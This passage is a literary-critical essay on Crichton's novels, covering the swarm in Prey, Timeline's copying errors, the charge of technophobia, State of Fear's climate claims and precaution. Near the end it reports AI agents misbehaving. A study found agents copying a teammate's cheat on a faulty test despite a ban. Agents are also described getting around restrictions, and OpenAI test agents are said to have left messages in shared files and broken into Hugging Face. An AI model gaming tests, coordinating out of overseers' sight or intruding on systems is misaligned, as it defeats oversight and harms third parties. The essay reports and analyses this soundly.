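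The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who liked the book, found a related flaw in its plot. In his essay "Dinomania" (1993), which Scherr quotes, he called it a "theoretically fatal inconsistency" that the sympathetic characters survive a series of events that should have killed everyone. If small accidents decide who lives, the guiltiest characters should not be the most likely to die. The criticism applies to the death of Hammond, whom compys eat after he falls down a hill. It applies less well to the novel as a whole, because Arnold dies trying to repair the damage and the epilogue reports that Malcolm is dead too, although the sequel brings him back.

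### How the swarm in *Prey* comes about

InGen's animals take years to outgrow their controls, while the swarms in *Prey* change from one day to the next. Xymos wants to sell the US Army a spy camera that nobody can shoot down, so it builds a cloud of flying robots, each smaller than a red blood cell, that together form an image. Each robot can hold only a small program, so it follows a few simple rules for responding to its neighbours. The cloud's flight is emergent behaviour, like that of a leaderless flock of birds.

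Such groups easily drift from their task because the members react to one another. The narrator, Jack Forman, had written a program at his previous job to solve this problem. It imitates the way a predator keeps pursuing its prey. Xymos, the company where his wife Julia is an executive, puts the program into the robots, which can also learn by repeating what has worked.

The swarms reproduce using bacteria, which supply chemicals that tiny "assemblers" turn into new robots. In the desert around the factory, the swarms that last longest leave the most successors, whether or not they make good cameras, so their learning comes to serve survival. They begin to kill animals and use the remains as raw material, and then they hunt people. Jack's program gave them the habit of pursuit, but nobody programmed their choice of victims or their tactics, which come from pursuit, learning and reproduction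 acting together.

Financial pressure leads Xymos to combine these parts. The Army withdraws its funding because the swarm cannot hold its shape in wind. Julia tries to turn the camera into a medical device that would travel through the bloodstream, and she tests it on herself, but the robots gradually take over her mind. The company's engineers can't solve the wind problem, so it also releases swarms outdoors in the hope that they will evolve a solution. Xymos thus encourages the breeding that Jurassic Park's controls are meant to prevent, because evolution looks cheaper than engineering.

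### What the physics allows

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who reviewed the novel for The New York Review of Books, objected first to the swarm's speed. For very small bodies, air behaves like a thick liquid, and the top speed of a swimmer or flyer is roughly proportional to its length. A robot small enough to pass through the capillaries of the lungs could move at most a tenth of an inch per second, "barely fast enough to chase a snail." Jack, running at five metres a second, would be about two thousand times faster. A breeze could carry the robots along, but they would go wherever the air went. Crichton is right that wind would be a problem for the swarm, but even weaker air currents would overpower it.

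Dyson also calculated that sunlight could not power the flight, even if the robots used all of it. A rough estimate supports him, though by a smaller margin than on speed. A robot seven thousandths of a millimetre across, the width of a red blood cell, would catch about 40 billionths of a watt in full sun. Pushing it through the air at running speed would take about the same power, leaving nothing for its computer even if it wasted none. Julia says the robots are even smaller, which would worsen the shortage because the sunlight a robot catches shrinks faster with its size than the drag does.

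Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, found a deeper fault in the way the swarm evolves in *Don't let Crichton's Prey scare you* (2003). He noted that the robots do not copy themselves. Assemblers make them, so a robot that has learned something useful needs a way to pass its program back to the assemblers, and Crichton describes none. Without inheritance, the swarm might still learn during its lifetime but could not evolve, just as a car that survives a crash does not improve the next car off the production line.

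Phoenix also questions how the robots could live peacefully in human bodies from the start, and even make their hosts look healthier. In the novel, the swarm learns by reproducing, as the less effective robots die off. Phoenix argues that it cannot reproduce inside a person because the body contains no gallium or arsenic for the electronics (the desert has little of either), so it has had no chance to learn how a human body works. He objects to the ending too, in which a virus that kills bacteria destroys the infected people within seconds. The bacteria help to make the robots but play no part in running them.

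Eric Drexler, whose writings in the 1980s made runaway replicators famous, later played down the danger. *A Map of the Nanoworld*, by Munshi, Kurian and colleagues, quotes his view that the easiest and most efficient manufacturing systems would lack the abilities needed for runaway replication.

Part of the premise of *Prey*, that a behaviour nobody intended can spread through a group of agents, does not depend on tiny robots. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, he set programming problems with one faulty test that only cheating code could pass, and the instructions forbade cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Vaid also built networks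 of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and placed one agent that kept cheating in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds when honest agents gave no warning. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. Unlike the swarms in *Prey*, these agents did not reproduce or evolve, and their underlying models stayed fixed. The cheating spread because agents read one another's work, and on the next problem in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat.

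### Whether the warning survives the errors

Despite the errors he listed, Dyson found Julia believable as a capable woman who cannot face the failure of her company and keeps taking bigger risks. He thought her story made the novel a serious warning that biological knowledge "irresponsibly applied means death." He compared it with Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), a novel about nuclear war that gets most of its physics wrong but still conveys something true.

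Shute's readers, however, already had good evidence that nuclear weapons could kill on a vast scale. *Prey* has to supply its own evidence that a swarm could, and the mechanism it describes would not work. Julia's conduct is a more plausible warning, because managers in any industry can gamble on a dangerous product. Dyson's larger claim, that biotechnology is as dangerous in this century as nuclear technology was in the last, needs support from outside the novel, but in the rest of the review he assumes the claim is true and discusses how people should respond.

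Phoenix thought the errors did matter, because Crichton asks readers in his introduction to take the danger seriously, and a frightened reader would learn nothing about the real risks of nanotechnology. He also doubted that a failing company could make a specialised product self-replicating within weeks when it could not keep the swarm together in a breeze. A real Julia might well have taken the same gamble, but on Phoenix's account the desert would have destroyed her swarm before it could improve.

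## Does Crichton blame technology, companies or experts?

### The copying errors in *Timeline*

*Timeline* blames a company more plainly than the other five works do, because ITC's managers know what is wrong with their machine and hide it. The machine records a traveller's body in complete detail and destroys it, and a copy that is never quite exact takes shape in the past. Blood vessels and skin can end up slightly out of line, and the errors build up because each trip copies the body left by the last one. Early in the novel one of ITC's physicists, Joseph Traub, turns up confused in the Arizona desert and dies in hospital. A scan shows abnormal blood vessels that baffle his doctors, and ITC's managers keep the cause secret.

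Errors that build up over repeated trips are easy to hide because most people seem healthy after one trip. A company that examined only new travellers could honestly report no injuries. ITC knows the trips can cause harm, because repeated travel has already driven its employee Rob Deckard insane. Its staff still persuade three young historians to fetch their professor from 1357. Their colleague David Stern refuses to go and learns about the errors after the others have left.

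ITC's founder, Robert Doniger, pays for the professor's excavation of a medieval site in France so that the company can rebuild it as an attraction. The reconstruction will be correct in every detail because ITC's travellers have seen the original. Doniger expects people who are tired of artificial entertainment to pay well for something authentic. He worries about the danger to the historians mainly because bad publicity could frighten investors. His own staff eventually send him to 1348, the year the Black Death reached the region, and leave him there.

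Perrow's theory explains little in this story, because ITC could have limited the number of trips and told travellers about the risk. Even the grenade that wrecks the landing pad is there because a guard broke ITC's rule against modern weapons. InGen and Xymos know less about their dangers than ITC does, but they are just as impatient. Liptak notes in *Cautionary Tale* that Hammond dismisses his own engineer's list of faults, and the roboticist Robin Murphy (2019) points out in *Prey (2002)* that Xymos releases its swarm partly to avoid regulation.

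### The charge of technophobia

Technophobia is fear or rejection of technology itself, rather than criticism of how people use it. *Be Afraid*, a 2002 review of *Prey* in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, accuses Crichton of technophobia and lists *The Andromeda Strain* among his "technophobic thrillers". It suggests that *Jurassic Park* could have been just as exciting if anti-biotechnology radicals had attacked harmless dinosaurs. It also argues that the real record contradicts the fears, since doctors use brain implants to treat Parkinson's disease, not to control minds, and NASA built elaborate containment systems for astronauts returning from the Moon.

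The NASA example is weaker than it looks, because the government in *The Andromeda Strain* also builds a containment system, and the novel is about how such a system fails. NASA's own system leaked. When Apollo 11 splashed down in the Pacific in July 1969, two months after the novel appeared, a diver passed isolation suits to the astronauts through the capsule's hatch, so any organism in the cabin air could have escaped. The leak did no harm because the Moon is lifeless. The reviewer's broader claim, that human foresight keeps new technology safe, depends on people who worry in advance. It counts against Crichton only if the lesson of his stories is that worrying is useless.

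The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Crichton suggests that readers may feel "the deck is stacked against any rational solution". That is true of *Westworld*, where nobody finds the cause of the breakdowns, and largely true of *The Andromeda Strain*, where Hall's correct theory comes too late. But *Airframe* follows an investigation that succeeds, and in *Timeline* Stern helps ITC's engineers work out how to repair the landing pad and bring the travellers home.

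Crichton builds each story around a system that fails, because the plot needs one. Readers never see, for example, a dinosaur park that has run safely for thirty years. Anyone who took the six works as a fair sample of new technology would badly overestimate how often it goes wrong.

### Systems, greed and experts

Phipps uses the word "technophobic" in the title of his essay but thinks it too simple a description of Crichton. He thinks Crichton was fascinated by technology and hated "the way systems squeeze out the human element". He finds the same attitude in *Travels*, the 1988 memoir in which Crichton objects to doctors who treat a patient as a problem in biochemistry. This reading suits Wildfire, where a baby lies alone in a metal room that no one can enter unprotected. It fits *Airframe* less well, since passengers die there because a man overrides an automatic system that would have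 saved them.

Hime (2002), in *Technological hubris and the science fiction of Michael Crichton*, places the fault in people's character. He studied seven of the novels and concluded that they show what happens when "greedy, imprudent, or arrogant men" control powerful technology. Doniger and Hammond easily fit that description, but Wildfire's planners fit it less well because they spent heavily on safety and had nothing to sell.

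*Jurassic President*, a hostile 2006 profile in The New Republic, argues that Crichton targets experts. According to the profile, he spent his career promoting one idea, that scientists, intellectuals, reporters and bureaucrats are corrupt and wrong, and his typical hero is a debunker who sees through them. It counts *Airframe* as an attack on the press. It also claims that Crichton prepared Americans for President George W. Bush's administration, which overrode its own scientists and economists.

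The six works support only part of this argument. Most of their heroes are experts: Grant is a palaeontologist, Malcolm a mathematician and Jack Forman a programmer. In *Airframe*, aircraft engineers are right and a television producer who knows little about aircraft is wrong. The experts portrayed unfavourably are usually too sure of something, as Wu is of his all-female rule and Stone is when he dismisses the jet crash as a fluke.

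The historian of medicine Joanna Radin writes in *Michael Crichton* (2025) that she read the novels as a girl who wanted to be a scientist. She took from them the idea that science was becoming too important to leave to scientists, which she found "both alluring and suspect". She reads *The Andromeda Strain* as a warning against letting a secret group of scientific men make decisions about germ warfare, so in her reading the problem is who gets to decide.

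### Crichton's replies

Crichton's own answer was surprisingly close to the arrangement that Radin warns against. In an August 1993 lecture at Chicago's Field Museum, made available by Meyerson Strategy, he said he had "no hope" that government could watch over biotechnology, because the field changed too fast. He wished "for the scientists themselves to exercise caution." He also explained his gloomy plots by saying that beneficial technology often doesn't make a very interesting story.

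Crichton (1999) developed the defence six years later in *Making dinosaurs is merely a fantasy*, an edited speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He told scientists that films make every profession look bad and that audiences enjoy being frightened. His more serious argument was that society promotes science and technology around the clock, and that promoters had oversold the benefits of advances such as the paperless office and the "friendly atom". He said the drawbacks have to appear somewhere and that stories are a good place for them.

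This counterweight argument explains why his stories are one-sided, but it works only for an audience that also hears the promoters. It also doesn't show that any particular fear is justified. An invented disaster can show readers how a failure might happen, but it isn't evidence of how likely the failure is, because the author decides the outcome.

In the same speech, Crichton called it "downright weird" to complain of inaccuracy in *Jurassic Park*, since nobody can make a dinosaur and the story is therefore a fantasy. That is a fair answer to a complaint about frog DNA, but it is hard to reconcile with the novel's introduction, which discusses the real biotechnology industry in the tone of a report, or with the introduction to *Prey*, where he asks readers to take the danger seriously. If Crichton wanted readers to heed his warnings, he had to accept questions about their accuracy.

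In *Michael Crichton*, a *Playboy* interview, Sheff asked Crichton about the charge that he was "antiscience". Crichton called it "baloney" and pointed to the natural history museums that were putting on *Jurassic Park* exhibitions. The exhibitions are good evidence that the story made people curious about dinosaurs, but we can't infer much from them about whether it made people trust geneticists. Someone can easily leave the cinema with more interest in fossils and less confidence in biotechnology companies. *What Jurassic Park Author Michael Crichton Thought About The Novel's Criticisms* (Scott, 2026) reprints the exchange.

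A better example from the interview is the mechanical respirator, which arrived in hospitals around the time Crichton was a medical student. Respirators saved accident victims who needed help for a few days. They also kept alive people who would otherwise have died naturally, and doctors had to decide when to switch the machines off before anyone had properly debated the question. Crichton saw this as typical of technology that develops faster than ethics. The respirator worked as intended and did a great deal of good, so his complaint can hardly be technophobia.

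Crichton's own life also suggests that he did not blame technology itself. According to *Spotlight on Michael Crichton’s Technological Developments*, a page on his official website, he taught himself to program in BASIC and wrote software that could recalculate a film's budget in about five minutes, a job that used to take days or weeks. He founded a company to sell it, and in 1995 he and two colleagues received a technical Academy Award for this kind of work. For *Westworld*, he had a computer process the shots from the gunslinger's point of view, although several experts told him it was impossible. He also founded a games company, which turned *Timeline*, his novel about a man who wants to sell the past as entertainment, into a computer game.

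All this shows that Crichton liked technology, which Reason's reviewer had already conceded. It doesn't settle what readers learn from his stories, because an author who likes technology can still write fiction that leaves readers afraid of it.

### *State of Fear* and the limits of prediction

In *State of Fear* (2004), Crichton seems to change sides. The villains are environmentalists who stage natural disasters to make the public afraid of global warming, and the hero, an MIT professor named John Kenner, argues that the science is too weak to act on. One character complains that politicians, lawyers and the media live by spreading fear. The New Republic's writer found this odd from a man who had made tens of millions of dollars by frightening people. The novel led to an hour-long meeting with President Bush in January 2005 and an invitation to testify at a Senate hearing on climate science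 that September.

In a message to readers at the end of the novel, Crichton accepts that carbon dioxide is increasing and that human activity is probably the cause, but he denies that anyone knows how much warming will follow. He writes that computer models differ by 400 per cent, and he offers a mockingly exact guess of 0.812436 degrees over the next century. He wants the models to forecast temperatures accurately for ten years before governments make expensive decisions.

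Crichton made the argument more generally in a Washington speech in November 2005. Never Yet Melted's *Michael Crichton’s 11/6 Speech in Washington on Complexity* (2005) quotes him as saying that most people assume "linearity, in a world that is largely non-linear". In a linear system, doubling the cause doubles the effect. As an example, he contrasted predictions of deaths from the Chernobyl nuclear accident with a UN report that found that psychological damage was the largest public health problem. His main case was the environment, and Anecdote's *Michael Crichton and complexity science* summarises the talk as a warning that linear thinking cannot manage the environment.

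The speech and the novels do share a distrust of prediction, since Malcolm argues from the same premise. But Crichton treats ignorance of a complex system as a reason to stop in *Jurassic Park* and as a reason to carry on in *State of Fear*. He could answer that cutting emissions is also a large intervention with unforeseeable effects. Adding billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air every year is an intervention too, however, and Malcolm would probably not have accepted disagreement among forecasts as a reason to continue it.

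Uncertainty can even strengthen the case for acting. Suppose damage grows with the square of warming. If 3 degrees of warming is certain, the damage is 9 units. If 1 degree and 5 degrees are equally likely, the average warming is still 3 degrees, but the expected damage is (1 + 25) / 2 = 13 units, because the bad outcome adds more damage than the good one avoids.

Chaos is also less of an obstacle to climate forecasts than to weather forecasts. Under the population rule x' = 4x(1 − x), for example, the population in any one generation soon becomes unpredictable, but its average over thousands of generations is about one half from nearly any starting value. Climate models forecast averages of this kind and how they shift as carbon dioxide increases, so they don't need to predict the weather on a given day.

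Climate scientists also objected to Crichton's handling of evidence. On RealClimate, where they write for the public, a contributor signing as mike (2004) reported in *Michael Crichton’s State of Confusion II* that the novel contained more errors than a first post had covered. One of the best-known errors concerns a 1988 forecast by the NASA scientist James Hansen, which Kenner says was wrong by 300 per cent. Hansen had published three scenarios, and that criticism used only the highest, although actual warming was much closer to the middle one.

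Crichton's ten-year test was reasonable, and climate models have since done fairly well on it. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later temperatures. Ten matched, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. Crichton's own guess has done worse, because the world warmed by roughly half of his figure for the whole century in the first two decades.

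### What caution would mean in practice

Crichton asked scientists to be cautious in 1993, but in *State of Fear* he called the precautionary principle self-contradictory. These positions are compatible if he rejected only a strict form of the principle. In his review of *Prey* for The New York Review of Books, Freeman Dyson describes that form as forbidding any action that increases the risk of a major disaster, whatever the benefits. Crichton's objection to this is sound, because a ban can also increase the risk of a major disaster. A government that stopped all work on dangerous viruses would also stop work on vaccines against them. A milder rule, requiring people who want to do something dangerous to show first that it is safe enough, avoids the contradiction.

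Dyson contrasts the strict principle with weighing risks against benefits and costs, including the loss of freedom a ban would cause. He defended the second view at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2001, in a debate with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted researchers to give up some lines of work entirely. The organisers had asked Dyson to take an extreme position, but his main example was moderate. In the 1970s, after biologists learned to splice DNA, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a halt to the experiments. Biologists around the world stopped for ten months while two international conferences worked out rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and banned the most dangerous. Dyson wrote in 2003 that no serious health hazard had come from the work in twenty-five years.

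The moratorium combined both approaches. It halted work as a precaution, before anyone had shown any harm, and the rules that ended it weighed one risk against another. Scientists began it themselves, which is very close to what Crichton wished for. InGen could have done something similar by pausing its breeding programme, asking outside biologists to check the controls, and keeping only small plant-eaters until an open-ended count showed that the controls worked.

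But InGen would have had to give up its secrecy first, and its investors would have had to wait. Many of the biologists who stopped in the 1970s worked in universities and published their results, and few had a product to sell. Appeals to scientists' consciences are likely to achieve less at a company like ITC, where the people who understand the danger work for the man who wants to hide it.

Dyson's other example counts against Crichton's hopelessness about government. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the year Crichton published *The Andromeda Strain*, in which a satellite collects germs. The biologist Matthew Meselson had convinced Henry Kissinger, Nixon's adviser, that the weapons endangered the United States more than any enemy. An international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly continued its large programme,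 so here too secrecy undid an agreement to be careful. Dyson still thought the ban worth having, because it gave other countries legal grounds to act when they discovered a violation.

### InGen and the AI companies

Writers in 2025 and 2026 have applied the novels to AI companies, and some focus on the companies' motives. In a 2025 German essay for 1E9, *Warum der 35 Jahre alte Roman Jurassic Park perfekt zum KI-Hype passt* ("Why the 35-year-old novel Jurassic Park fits the AI hype perfectly"), Wolfgang Kerler compares the race between OpenAI, Google and Meta with the biotechnology boom that Crichton described, in which start-ups worked in secret and in a hurry. Berenson, in *Dreams of future past*, also turns to Crichton after arguing that the major AI companies put speed ahead of safety.

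Others focus on the technology. The American Spectator's *How the Author of Jurassic Park Foresaw the Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2026) connects Crichton with chatbots that many people now take to be conscious. In TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026), Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, compares AI agents that get around their restrictions with velociraptors that get past the fences. He says researchers are having a "clever girl" moment, quoting a line from Spielberg's film. Kerler makes a similar comparison, as he sees the dinosaurs as an invention that its makers don't fully understand.

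In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left one another messages in shared files and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that OpenAI chose to connect a particular kind of unpredictable program to powerful tools and let it run unsupervised. He rejects the idea of AI as an escaped animal and wants regulators to hold companies strictly liable for the damage such systems do.

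Newport's argument also implies that Doniger is to blame, but the raptor comparison is still useful. A patient laboratory with no competitors would have less reason to run agents unsupervised. If it ran them anyway, they might still find gaps in their restrictions that its staff had missed, so changing the incentives would not remove the need for better restrictions. The comparison with ITC is weaker on secrecy, at least in this case, because OpenAI published details of the attack, including passages from the agents' written reasoning.
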